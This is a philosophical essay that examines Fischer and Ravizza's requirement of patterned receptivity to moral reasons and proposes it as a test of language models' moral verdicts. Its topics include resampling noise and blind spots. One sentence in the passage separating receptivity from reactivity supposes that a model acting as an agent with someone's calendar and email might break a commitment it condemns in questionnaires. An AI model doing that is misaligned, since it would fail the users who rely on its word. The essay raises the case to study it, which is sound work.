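# Patterned receptivity to moral reasons as a test for language models

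## Guidance control and the recognition of reasons

Patterned receptivity to moral reasons is a condition that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza place on responsible agents. A reason, in their sense, is a fact that counts for or against doing something. An agent meets the condition by recognising reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that other people can understand. Fischer and Ravizza published the idea in 1998 with human beings in mind, but it also suggests a test for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can collect a model's verdicts on as many moral scenarios as they like and check whether the verdicts are coherent.

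In one case, someone asks a model whether it would be wrong to break a promise to help Jim move house just to watch a good film on television. The model answers that it would be wrong and cites the promise. The person then asks the same question with Jim's name changed to Jill, and the model answers that it would not be wrong.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, tell a similar story about a human friend. He breaks a promise to Jim and admits that the promise was a reason to act differently. Then he breaks a promise to Jill and says he doesn't see how that promise was a reason. They think we should disbelieve him. Either he does see the reason in Jill's case and is being obstinate, or he was mistaken or lying about having seen it in Jim's. A model's answers are harder to interpret, because obstinacy and lying may be the wrong categories. It is also possible that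 the model would have given a different answer about Jim if the person had asked twice.

### What kind of control responsibility requires

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) begin with a worry about control. People ordinarily picture the future as a set of branching paths, with more than one open to them. Causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, seems to leave only one path. If moral responsibility requires open alternatives, perhaps nobody is responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether it does require them. Fischer has a motive for hoping it does not, since he holds in *My Way Precis* that people's status as responsible agents should not depend on what theoretical physicists conclude.

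Fischer's main evidence is a kind of thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one version, from *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* (Fischer, 1998), Sam plans to kill the mayor of his town because he dislikes the mayor's progressive taxes. His friend Jack approves but worries that Sam might waver, so he secretly installs a device in Sam's brain that will force him to go through with it at the first sign of hesitation. Sam shoots the mayor without hesitating, so the device does nothing.

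Sam could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as guilty as he would if the device had never existed. Peter van Inwagen disagrees in part. He holds that a person is responsible for a fact only if he could at some point have prevented it from being a fact, and Sam could not have kept the mayor alive. Fischer answers with a case in which Sam and Jack are strangers who happen to shoot the mayor at the same moment. Each bullet is enough to kill, and neither man could have stopped the other. By van Inwagen's principle, nobody is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, though each man might still be responsible for his own act of shooting. Fischer finds this very hard to believe, but he concedes that he has no conclusive argument against it.

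Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Regulative control is real access to alternatives, which Sam lacks. Sam does have guidance control, which Fischer thinks is all the control that responsibility requires. An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

"Mechanism" is a deliberately loose word for the process that actually produces an action, which in Sam's case is ordinary deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) identifies the mechanism with the features of an agent that caused the action, rather than with everything that makes up the agent. If we consider Sam as a whole, including Jack's device, no reason would have stopped him. Had he learned that police were waiting at every door and begun to waver, the device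 would have made him shoot anyway. But the wavering would have been his deliberation responding to a reason, and only his deliberation produced the actual shooting. Fischer therefore holds fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, leaves Jack out, and asks what that mechanism would have produced if the reasons had been different.

Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, explains that these hypothetical cases help to describe the dispositions of the process that actually took place, and are not meant to show that Sam had other options. In the same way, thinking about what would happen if someone dropped a glass describes the unbroken glass on the shelf. Most of these cases must stay hypothetical for a person, but one can run them on a model, which is a large part of the appeal of turning the condition into a test. On this account, an agent can have guidance control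 even if prior causes determine everything the agent does, so the fact that a model is a computation doesn't by itself rule out guidance control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* includes the complaint that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way of telling when two cases involve the same mechanism and rely on examples and intuition instead. Ishtiyaque Haji tries to improve on this by specifying that the desire that moves the agent and the agent's scheme of values stay constant. Anyone who tests a model faces the same problem and must decide what to keep constant about the system while the scenarios change.

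### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Responsiveness to reasons consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the ones recognised. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matilda is enjoying a dance when she hears that her mother has been badly hurt and needs her. Matilda is receptive to this reason, since she sees that she ought to go and says so, but she doesn't react to it and keeps waltzing.

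What Fischer and Ravizza call strong reasons-responsiveness is too demanding a condition for moral responsibility. It requires that whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the mechanism leads the agent to recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act. Matilda fails this condition because she knows what she should do and doesn't do it. Anyone who knowingly does wrong also fails it, so their wrongdoing would excuse them, even though they are the people others have the best grounds to blame.

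Fischer's earlier account therefore went to the other extreme. Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. This condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Matilda would stop dancing for exactly $1,000 but for no other sum, not even a larger one. She meets the condition, but something is badly wrong with the way she handles reasons. Requiring more scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because she might also stop for any stranger in a green tie, and her responses to reasons would be no more rational.

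The mature view lies in between, and it gets there by treating the two capacities differently. Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility makes more stringent demands on recognising reasons than on reacting to them, and they name the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini set out its two clauses:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, which means that the cases in which the agent would recognise sufficient reason to do otherwise form an understandable pattern.
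- The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible scenario the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be a moral one.

One scenario is enough for reactivity because Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. They make no such claim about receptivity, so they require it to be patterned.

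A more sensible Matilda would stop dancing for $1,000 or more, and for various other incentives of similar weight. She recognises her mother's injury as a reason to leave but stays anyway. Her mechanism is moderately responsive, so people can fairly blame her for staying if she also meets the other conditions.

The puzzle about Jim and Jill falls under receptivity. When the model judges an act wrong, that is evidence that its mechanism recognizes a reason against the act. The worry is that the mechanism seems to recognize the promise as a reason under one name but not the other.

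### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the function assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers adjust the function's internal numbers, usually billions or more, until it predicts an enormous quantity of existing text well. Then they adjust the numbers further so that it follows instructions and gives answers that human or automated graders rate highly. To answer a question, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. This procedure produces the verdict on Jim's promise and, in many recent models, a long stretch of written reasoning before it.

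The random draw is the main reason why one prompt can give different answers. Suppose, to keep things simple, that everything comes down to a single word, and that after the question about Jim the function assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.8 and "fine" a probability of 0.2. Over many runs, about one answer in five will be "fine". Whoever runs the model can tilt these odds with a setting called temperature. Before there are any probabilities, each token *i* has a score *z*, and the chance of drawing it is

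$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. If the odds are four to one at *T* = 1, then lowering *T* to 0.5 squares them to sixteen to one, and "fine" turns up about 6% of the time. Raising *T* to 2 takes the square root, and "fine" turns up a third of the time. At a temperature of zero the system simply takes the top-scoring token, which ought to remove the variation. In practice some often survives, because computers round numbers and can add them up in a different order from one run to the next. A near tie can then go either way, and one different token early on can send a long answer somewhere else entirely.

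Suppose the name makes no difference in the Jim and Jill example, and the model condemns the broken promise 80% of the time in both cases. A person who asks once about each has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of seeing the model condemn only the broken promise to Jim, and the same chance of seeing it condemn only the one to Jill. The two verdicts will therefore differ 32% of the time, although the model treats Jim and Jill identically. This variation between runs of the same prompt is resampling noise, and a single pair of answers can't distinguish it from a real difference in how the model handles the two cases. Distinguishing them requires asking each question many times and comparing how often the model condemns each broken promise.

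### What a pass would establish

A model passes the test if, over many scenarios, each run many times, its verdicts track moral reasons in an understandable pattern. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality, as Fischer and Ravizza require. A model that passes meets one necessary condition for guidance control. On their account, a clear failure would be more conclusive than a pass, because a mechanism without regular receptivity can't give its owner guidance control, however well it does on everything else.

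Passing the test would not show whether a model reacts to the reasons it recognises. A model that condemns broken promises in every questionnaire might still break a commitment when it runs as an agent with access to someone's calendar and email. Reactivity requires only one scenario in which the model does otherwise because of a reason it recognises, but a list of verdicts is no evidence that such a scenario exists.

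Ownership is even further from being established. Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be the agent's own because of cases of manipulation. If someone secretly implanted a reasons-responsive mechanism in a person, what she then did would hardly seem to be her doing. On their account, a person makes a mechanism her own through a historical process of taking responsibility for it, typically during her moral education. Fischer lists three requirements for this. The person must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target for reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

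The second requirement is disputed. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes Phil, who seems responsible by every ordinary standard but, under another philosopher's influence, no longer sees himself as a fair target for resentment. The 1998 account implies that Phil is not responsible for what he does. Fischer is unsure about the case and is willing to consider dropping the requirement. Other critics question the third requirement, asking whether a manipulator could implant the right beliefs, properly based on evidence, along with everything else.

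These questions are hard to answer for a language model. Its mechanism and its statements about itself both come from its developer's training, so a statement that it accepts blame is rather weak evidence that it has taken responsibility for anything. We also cannot determine whether training is more like implantation or an upbringing by testing the model on scenarios about promises, however many we use.

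Even guidance control would not be enough for responsibility, because Fischer and Ravizza mean it to cover only the part that concerns freedom. Responsibility also has an epistemic condition, which concerns what the agent knows. A man who misses Jill's moving day because someone lied to him about the date may have had full guidance control of everything he did that morning, but Jill would still be wrong to blame him.

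## What makes a pattern of recognised reasons understandable

A single decision is weak evidence of how well a person grasps reasons. If a friend refuses to buy a very expensive concert ticket, she has presumably recognised that the price is a reason not to buy it. To find out whether she understands prices in general, we would have to ask how she would judge other prices. Fischer and Ravizza build this idea into their definition of regular receptivity. It is hard to say which sets of answers make sense, and just as hard to say what we can infer from a sensible set about the original decision.

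### The two clauses of the definition

In the version that Todd and Tognazzini set out, a mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if and only if two things are true:

1. There are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the sufficient reason.
2. Those scenarios make up an understandable pattern of recognising reasons.

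A sufficient reason is one weighty enough to justify acting differently. To recognise one, an agent has to see both that a fact counts and how much it counts. Someone who notices that a ticket would cost her the house but regards this as a mild drawback has not recognised a sufficient reason.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate both clauses with a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic, which you buy for $50 after ordinary deliberation. To check the first clause, we imagine that the ticket costs $5 million and you deliberate in the same way. If you would see that price as a sufficient reason not to buy, your mechanism is at least somewhat receptive to reasons.

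Now suppose you would see $5 million as too much for the ticket, but not $6 million. Whatever makes $5 million excessive applies even more strongly to $6 million, so anyone who understood the objection to the lower price would also object to the higher one. You might have an explanation, such as a belief that the $6 million ticket comes with the orchestra's concert hall. Without one, Todd and Tognazzini conclude, you are not morally responsible for buying the ticket. This is striking because the ticket you actually bought cost $50, and the problem is only how you would have judged a different price.

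A variant from Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, helps to explain why hypothetical prices matter. Eric sees the $1,000 price of a Super Bowl ticket as a reason not to buy one, but he would not see a price of $1,001, $1,002, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason. Coates and Swenson say that Eric seems not to grasp the significance of the reason he did recognise. If he had objected to the expense itself, he would have objected to a greater expense too. Perhaps he just dislikes round numbers. On this reading, the second clause requires success in other cases, and those cases are also our evidence that the original success was genuine.

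Recognising a reason also differs from knowing the fact that provides it. In an example from *Responsibility and Situationism* (Warmke 2022), a large metal shield hides an injured man from someone walking past. We excuse the walker for not helping, but there is nothing wrong with her receptivity to reasons. Her receptivity would be at fault if she saw the man and didn't see his injury as a reason to stop. Similarly, when a language model overlooks a promise that the prompt never mentioned, this isn't evidence that it fails to recognise reasons. It would be evidence only if the model had the relevant fact and gave it no weight.

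### Why more reasons do not make a pattern

The example of Matilda's weakness for green ties suggested that additional reasons need not form a pattern. The philosopher Michael McKenna, following Fischer and Ravizza, makes the point with Edwina, who helps a man called Edward and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. In an expanded version of the case, she would also have refused if Edward had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic. McKenna remarks that this "pattern" would be just as perverse as the cap on its own.

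Nothing connects the items on Edwina's list. Someone who learns about the cap and the song is no better able to guess the garlic, and even if the list had a thousand such items, an onlooker could not predict the next one. But someone who hears that a sensible buyer objects to $1,000 can predict that she would also object to $1,001 and to many other prices nobody has mentioned. This suggests that a rough mark of an understandable pattern is that someone who knows part of it can work out much of the rest.

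A second fault in Edwina's reasons is that none of them bears on whether Edward needs help or how much of a burden helping him would be. Reasons can have this fault and still form an understandable pattern. If Edwina were a lifelong Red Sox fan who couldn't bear the Yankees, we could predict that a Yankees scarf would also have put her off, and that a Mets cap probably would not. We would understand her perfectly well but think her petty. Whether we can understand a pattern also depends a great deal on how much we know about the agent.

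### The imagined interviewer

Fischer and Ravizza propose checking whether a pattern makes sense by imagining that, after the agent has acted, a third party interviews her about which facts she would have taken as sufficient reasons to act differently. McKenna describes the interviewer as an idealised person who is sane and reasonable, and the interview as a modest way of making sure that the pattern is not bizarre and that the agent is in touch with reality. The interview need not take place, and Todd and Tognazzini add that the agent need only be disposed, in an appropriate sense, to tell a story that makes sense of her pattern.

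Ordinary conversations can also provide some evidence of a pattern. In Coates and Swenson's main example, Marcia promises to pick a friend up at the airport but fails to show up because she is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. When the friend rebukes her, she admits that she had sufficient reason to come and mentions that she has been failing all her friends lately. Coates and Swenson treat the second remark as evidence of a pattern because it shows Marcia applying the reason she recognises in this case to her other friends.

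Summarising their account near the end of the 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that the pattern must be understandable to a third party "who understands the agent's values and beliefs". Without this addition, many sensible people would seem erratic. A dinner guest might turn down the soup, the jelly and the Parmesan, then eat a large plate of another cheese. Her host sees no connection until he learns that she avoids anything that requires killing an animal, and that chicken stock, gelatine and the calf rennet in Parmesan all do. He doesn't have to share her values to follow the pattern. He may also need to know her beliefs, since if she wrongly thinks that the bread contains lard, refusing it fits the pattern too.

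Judging the pattern relative to the agent's values and beliefs makes the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. Edwina's hatred of the Yankees made an absurd exception intelligible, and a sufficiently elaborate delusion could do the same for almost anything. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require the pattern to have some grounding in reality. Judging the pattern this way also requires an observer who can understand the agent's values and beliefs, and it isn't obvious who that should be when the agent is a machine.

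A language model is in one way an ideal subject for the interview, because it will answer questions about thousands of cases. But it can usually produce a fluent justification for whatever it has just answered. It might well justify even the answer that $5 million is too much for a ticket and $6 million is not. Marcia's remark about her other friends is better evidence than a justification given on request, because nobody had asked her to make her pattern look coherent.

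### Why some of the reasons must be moral

An agent could satisfy all the conditions so far without any moral sense. A shoplifter, for example, might pay close attention to cameras, guards, resale prices and the length of prison sentences. He might see two cameras as a stronger reason to leave than one, and a guard at the door as a stronger reason still. An interviewer would find this pattern easy to understand, but the shoplifter would not see the shopkeeper's loss as a reason not to steal in any scenario.

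Fischer and Ravizza exclude the shoplifter by requiring that some of the reasons the agent recognises be moral. Warmke reports that most theorists who tie responsibility to reasons agree that the agent must be able to respond to moral reasons. He points out that we are inclined to excuse people who cannot tell right from wrong, and that very young children may not yet be able to recognise moral reasons. We may still have to lock the shoplifter up, but resenting him for ignoring the shopkeeper's interests seems to presuppose that he could see them as mattering.

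A language model could resemble the shoplifter. It might call an act wrong whenever the scenario mentions a law or company policy against it, and permissible otherwise. Its verdicts would be regular and predictable, but they would be no evidence that the model recognises promises or pain as reasons, since it would give the same verdicts if the scenario involved no promises or pain.

The requirement is weak in that it covers only *some* moral reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza don't specify how many or which. An agent who understands that promises and other people's pain matter but has no idea of fairness could still satisfy it.

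### How much irregularity to allow

Fischer and Ravizza say in a footnote that the regularity in the pattern of reasons a person recognises "need not be absolute", since everyone makes some mistakes. They add that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement.

Warmke describes a woman who gives generously to a charity for starving children, and whom many equally weighty reasons would move to give to other charities. But she doesn't see helping people with AIDS as a reason of similar weight, and she would not give to a charity that does it. Warmke thinks this gap doesn't make her gift to the starving children any less free. Warmke also describes a compulsive handwasher who would stop washing if someone threatened her with a gun. She responds to some reasons, but too few for us to hold her responsible. The threshold for responsibility lies somewhere between these two cases, and Warmke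 calls the question of what determines it "vexed".

Placing someone on this scale requires knowing where her mistakes fall as well as how many she makes. Two people might each overlook a moral reason in one case out of a hundred. The first does so when she is tired or distracted, so her mistakes can involve any reason, and she could have recognised each one she missed. The second always misses the same reason. The philosopher David Brink, whom Warmke discusses, distinguishes having a capacity from using it properly, and holds that we excuse people for lacking the capacity but not for failing to use it. By that standard, the first person usually has no excuse, while the second may have one, but only for cases involving the reason she always misses.

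### Tony's blind spot

Todd and Tognazzini use a blind spot of this kind to argue that regular receptivity is not enough for responsibility, even together with reactivity and ownership. They imagine a man named Tony who slaps you across the face. The pain this will cause you is a reason not to do it, but Tony cannot recognise it as one in any possible scenario where his actual kind of mechanism operates. The incapacity extends only to you, and nobody can explain why. He can see that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and likewise for Brian and everybody else.

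It seems unfair to blame Tony for slapping you, since he had no way of seeing what was wrong with it. Todd and Tognazzini anticipate the reply that people can deserve blame for acting on a vile motive, whatever else they fail to see. They therefore stipulate that Tony slaps you merely to amuse a friend. Some readers will think that hitting a person to get a laugh is vile enough, and they will probably still blame Tony.

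The example is awkward for everyone else because Tony meets Fischer and Ravizza's conditions so well. He recognises the right reasons in a very wide range of cases, with a single exception, and the conditions don't require perfect regularity. He is also reactive, since in some scenario he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. If the mechanism is also his own, he has guidance control of the slap.

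Fischer and Ravizza might reply that a pattern with such an odd gap is not understandable, so Tony isn't responsible for slapping you. But receptivity belongs to the mechanism, and the same mechanism operates when Tony slaps Jessica. If it isn't regularly receptive, the theory wrongly implies that he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica or anyone else, although he sees that their pain counts against it. If the pattern is understandable, the theory still goes wrong, because it holds him responsible for slapping you.

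Tony seems to have one capacity for practical reasoning, with a gap where you are concerned. We might try to avoid the problem by treating his deliberation about you and his deliberation about Jessica as different mechanisms, and judging each separately. But critics have long complained that the theory has no principled way of telling mechanisms apart, and Fischer and Ravizza (2000) concede in *Replies* that they have not worked one out. And if we allowed a new mechanism for each person Tony meets, it would be hard not to allow a new one for each occasion, which would leave little to vary and no pattern to look for.

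Explaining Tony's exception doesn't help. Todd and Tognazzini leave it unexplained, but we could add that a bitter childhood quarrel with you eventually left him unable to care whether you are hurt. An interviewer who heard about the quarrel would find Tony's pattern more understandable, so Tony would satisfy the condition more easily, but he would be just as unable to see your pain as a reason.

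### Three repairs

Todd and Tognazzini do not think that Tony's case refutes the theory, and they consider three ways to repair it. The simplest borrows from Fischer and Ravizza's view of reactivity, which says that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza apply this view to Fred, a character invented by Alfred Mele, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would leave only for something as frightening as a raging fire. They conclude that, since his mechanism could react to the fire, it could also have reacted to the wedding. They hold him responsible for staying at home, though they are not inclined to blame him. If recognition worked in the same way, Tony's ability to see Jessica's pain as a reason would guarantee that he could see yours as one, and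 the example would be impossible.

This repair extends the claim about reactivity to recognition. Many critics already reject that claim, including McKenna, Derk Pereboom and Gary Watson, and Fischer has argued that the fundamentals of the theory would survive without it. It would be unfortunate to save the theory by extending a part that its defenders were thinking of giving up. The claim is also less plausible for recognition. Todd and Tognazzini question whether we should say that a patch of local blindness is impossible, and Warmke's charity donor has such a patch but seems a perfectly ordinary person.

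A more modest repair makes receptivity "part of a piece". On this view, anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type, but people may be blind to entire types. Todd and Tognazzini find this intuitively appealing, and they make the point with their story about the promises to Jim and Jill. By the same reasoning, anyone who can see Jessica's pain as a reason can also see yours as one.

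The difficulty, which Todd and Tognazzini credit to Randolph Clarke, is that we can enlarge the blind spot. Suppose Tony is blind to pain as a reason, no matter whose pain it is, but receptive to every other type of reason. Suppose also that the pain he will cause is the only reason not to act. He still cannot see that reason, and it still seems unfair to blame him. Yet his mechanism is receptive to most reasons, and we have already agreed not to require receptivity to all of them.

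The repair also relies on a way of sorting reasons into types. The reason not to slap someone could be classified as "pain", "pain that I cause" or "pain to a person I know", and each classification rules out different blind spots. If two reasons belong to the same type when no morally relevant difference separates them, we need to know which differences are morally relevant before we can say what an agent can recognise.

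Todd and Tognazzini recommend the last repair, which keeps the definition of regular receptivity but also requires the mechanism to be receptive to the actual reason. This means there must be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason to do otherwise is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, so the theory now gives the right answer in both cases. Todd and Tognazzini argue that the old conditions concern whether a mechanism works properly in the abstract, and don't connect it to the circumstances in which the agent acted.

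I think this is the best of the three, but it has two problems. The first is that it depends on what counts as the same reason. If the reason not to slap you is that it would hurt *somebody*, Tony recognises that reason whenever he spares Jessica, so he passes. To get the right answer, we have to describe the reason as *your* pain. The second is that the condition is easy to meet, since one scenario is enough. If Tony can see your pain as a reason only when you are wearing a Yankees cap, and you aren't wearing one when he slaps you, he meets the new condition but is hardly better placed than before to see what is wrong with slapping you. This problem led Fischer and Ravizza to require a pattern, and it comes back here for a single reason.

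The third problem is moral. Tony's blindness to one person's pain seems odd but harmless in a philosophical example. If he were blind in the same way to the pain of everyone of a certain race, he would be a familiar kind of racist, and many people would be reluctant to accept that his inability to see that their pain matters frees him of responsibility for how he treats them.

### Degrees of receptivity

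Coates and Swenson think that agents above the threshold for responsibility can still be more or less receptive to reasons, and that they are more or less responsible accordingly. This goes further than Fischer and Ravizza, who treat responsibility as something an agent either has or lacks and allow degrees only for blameworthiness. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in *Replies* Fischer and Ravizza suggest that detailed profiles of an agent's receptivity and reactivity might help structure a theory of praise and blame. Fred is their example of someone responsible but not blameworthy.

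Coates and Swenson describe two ways to be more receptive. The first is to be sensitive to a wider range of reasons. Tara, a knowledgeable wine snob, recognises reasons for choosing a bottle that most of us would miss. Jared is regularly receptive in general, but he misses many reasons of etiquette because he grew up in a home that cared little for manners. A person's range can also shrink. Coates and Swenson suggest that someone as depressed as Marcia may no longer see a sunny day as a reason to go for a walk.

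The second way is to recognise reasons in a more intelligible pattern. Larry has very little money to spare. He sees that a Super Bowl ticket costing more than $1,000 is too expensive for him, but he doesn't see this about tickets costing more than $500. Coates and Swenson say that his receptivity is less intelligible than that of an equally poor person who also objects to prices above $500, but that he isn't obviously irrational. He would be if he objected to $1,000 and not to $1,001.

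Larry's answers are consistent, since he judges every price above his limit too high. The limit is strange for a man of his means, but an observer could not notice this without knowing what he earns. If he earned ten times as much, the same answers would be unremarkable. Checking whether a model's verdicts move in the right direction as the stakes rise would therefore catch an agent like Eric but miss one like Larry.

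Coates and Swenson apply the proposal to Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37. Each has robbed a convenience store. Both are regularly receptive and weakly reactive, but Alexandra naturally seems less responsible. Reactivity doesn't obviously explain why. Either of them would have left the store alone on learning that it had security cameras, and a sign on the door might have been enough to tell them. So Coates and Swenson look to receptivity. Young teenagers appreciate a narrower range of moral reasons than adults do and apply them in a less principled way, because it takes experience to judge moral situations with the subtlety they require. Coates and Swenson grant that teenagers also have weaker impulse control, so reactivity is part of the full explanation of Alexandra's case.

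Coates and Swenson's proposal faces the same objection about bigots as the last repair. If less receptive people are less responsible, then a racist who doesn't see that people of other races have a claim to equal treatment would seem to be less responsible for his racism, yet racists are the people we most resent. Coates and Swenson reply that the racist is often responsible for his own blindness. He may once have seen the reasons clearly and then dulled his ability to see them by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts. If so, his responsibility is not much reduced, just as someone can't escape an obligation by tying himself to a chair. They admit that they have no full account of how past choices must lead to present blindness, although they suspect that the person must have been able to foresee the result.

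Coates and Swenson accept the conclusion for other racists, who did not blind themselves. They compare Robert, who lives in the American South before the Civil War, with David, who lives today. Robert is less aware of the reasons for treating people of all races as equals because of the culture he grew up in. They say he is responsible and blameworthy for his attitudes, but less so than David. This seems right to me about Robert as they describe him, since they suspect he could see enough to deserve condemnation. It leaves open what to say about a person whose upbringing completely hid the relevant reasons from him.

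Treating receptivity as a matter of degree does not by itself solve the problem of Tony. He would score near the top on range, because he misses only one person's pain, and would lose only a little on intelligibility. A single overall score would make him almost fully responsible for slapping you, which is nearly as bad as the verdict we were trying to avoid. Coates and Swenson offer a better option, sensitivity to the domain of reasons in question, as with Tara and wine. We could then say that Tony's receptivity is excellent in general but that he has none where you are concerned. But if we choose domains narrow enough to isolate you, we have more or less adopted Todd and Tognazzini's condition about the actual reason.

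### The reason in the case at hand

The same difficulty arises for people with no strange blind spots. In 1973 the psychologists Darley and Batson asked seminary students to walk across campus and give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each came across a man slumped in an alley, who was working with the researchers. Of the students in little hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those in a great hurry.

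Warmke, who recounts the study, doubts that hurrying deprived the students of their receptivity. They presumably would not have walked past a man who was on fire or had an axe in his skull, which is some evidence that they kept a general capacity to respond to moral reasons and merely used it badly. But he acknowledges that if trivial features of a situation repeatedly led people to miss good reasons, it would at some point become hard to believe that their capacity was intact, and he doesn't know where that point lies.

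In *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, Sartorio (2018) raises a related objection to defending people's responsiveness by appealing to patterns of hypothetical scenarios. As Warmke explains it, the problem is which features of the actual situation to keep. Imagining a hurried student with an hour to spare does not show whether the student could have seen the reason to help while in a hurry, so the hurry has to stay. But if we keep every feature, we only reproduce the actual situation and learn nothing about the range of reasons the student can recognise. A theory that relies on patterns needs a principled way of choosing what to vary, and Sartorio thinks it lacks one.

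Manuel Vargas keeps the hypothetical scenarios but restricts them to ones relevantly like the actual situation, so we would judge the hurried student by what he would do in other hurried situations. Sartorio prefers to do without them and asks whether the agent was suitably sensitive to reasons in the actual sequence of events that led to the action. Vargas's view would be easier to turn into a test of a language model, because Sartorio's would require us to look inside the process that produced a single verdict. But Vargas's approach works only if the tester can say which situations are relevantly alike.

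Whichever side of this dispute is right, judging the overall pattern does not settle whether the agent could have recognised the reason in a particular case. Suppose a landlord tells a model that a tenant is recovering from surgery and asks whether it would be wrong to evict the tenant next week. The model answers that it would not. Someone complains, and the developer replies that the model recognised illness as a moral reason in 490 out of 500 test scenarios. That record makes it more likely that the model could have recognised the reason here too, but an agent with Tony's kind of blind spot would have a record at least as good.

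To investigate the complaint, one would keep the tenant's surgery in the story, vary details such as the landlord's tone, the length of notice and the amount of unpaid rent, and run each version many times. If the model recognises the reason in some versions, it meets the letter of Todd and Tognazzini's extra condition, although recognising it only when the landlord is polite would raise the Yankees cap problem again. If it never does, each version adds to the evidence for a blind spot, but the evidence can't be conclusive, because the condition requires only that the model would recognise the reason in one possible scenario, and nobody can test them all.

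## What it means for the pattern to be grounded in reality

Suppose a man named Warren believes that his neighbour's harmless television aerial is slowly poisoning him, and he decides to saw it off one night. He says that a second aerial would give him even more reason to act, and that he would leave the aerial alone if the neighbour moved out and nobody used it. He also recognises moral reasons. He plans to wait until the neighbour's children are away, in case the aerial falls on somebody, and he agrees that sawing off a harmless aerial would be vandalism. Anyone who knows what Warren believes can follow his pattern and guess what he would say about a satellite dish, but the pattern depends on a false belief.

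Fischer and Ravizza exclude people like Warren by requiring the pattern to be at least minimally grounded in reality. They do little to develop this requirement, and they leave it out of the summary near the end of their 1998 book, which Coates and Swenson quote. Warren meets all of the summary's conditions on recognising reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the requirement as a "coherent or sane pattern", but Warren's pattern is coherent but not sane.

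A natural interpretation is that the clause excludes patterns that rest on beliefs no evidence could shift. "Minimally" can't mean that all the agent's beliefs must be true. The dinner guest who refuses bread because she wrongly thinks it contains lard has made an ordinary mistake, and she would eat it if the baker showed her the recipe. But if an engineer tested the aerial and found nothing, Warren would conclude that the neighbour had bribed the engineer.

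Whether Warren passes also depends on which beliefs we look at. He is right about saws, ladders, children and the law of property, so he is in touch with reality about nearly everything. He passes if the clause applies to his beliefs as a whole, and fails only if it applies to the belief that supplies his reason for sawing. Tony raised the same difficulty, since a good general record can hide a failure in the case at hand.

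### Three things "reality" could mean

Warren is wrong about a plain fact. On what we can call the factual reading, the clause concerns only this kind of failure.

An agent named Hugo might have no false beliefs of this kind but think that the taller person in any dispute is in the right, and the more so the greater the difference in height. He measures people accurately and always applies his rule. If reality includes facts about what counts morally, Hugo is out of touch with it, because height is not a moral reason. On the reasons reading, an agent must treat at least some real moral reasons, such as pain and promises, as reasons.

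Finally, two sisters might agree about how farmers raise and kill pigs, and agree that the pigs' suffering counts against eating bacon, but disagree about whether eating it is wrong. On the correctness reading, which demands a correct moral view, at least one sister probably has a pattern that isn't grounded in reality, and nobody can say which without settling the ethics of eating meat. The correctness reading therefore demands far too much for a clause that begins with "minimally".

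The philosopher Susan Wolf comes closest to defending the correctness reading. Her Reason View, set out in *Freedom within Reason* (1990), holds that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, "in accordance with the True and the Good". According to Fischer and Ravizza's review of the book, *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), she arrives at this view by rejecting the idea that people are responsible whenever they govern themselves by their own values. Insanity, psychological conditioning or a terribly deprived childhood can leave someone with a complete set of values and full power to act on them, yet we may still doubt that the person deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view as requiring an anchor outside the agent's own psychology.

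Wolf requires only the *ability* to act in accordance with the True and the Good, so a person with mistaken moral views meets her condition if he could have seen that they were mistaken. If responsibility required actually having the correct view, people could escape blame for cruelty just by being sincerely wrong about it. She also thinks that reason constrains our values without fully fixing them, so several courses of action may be right, and perhaps neither sister is mistaken. A responsible agent has to be able to appreciate that more than one course of action may be right. In her view, an agent's moral vision need only be extensive and clear enough for the purposes at hand.

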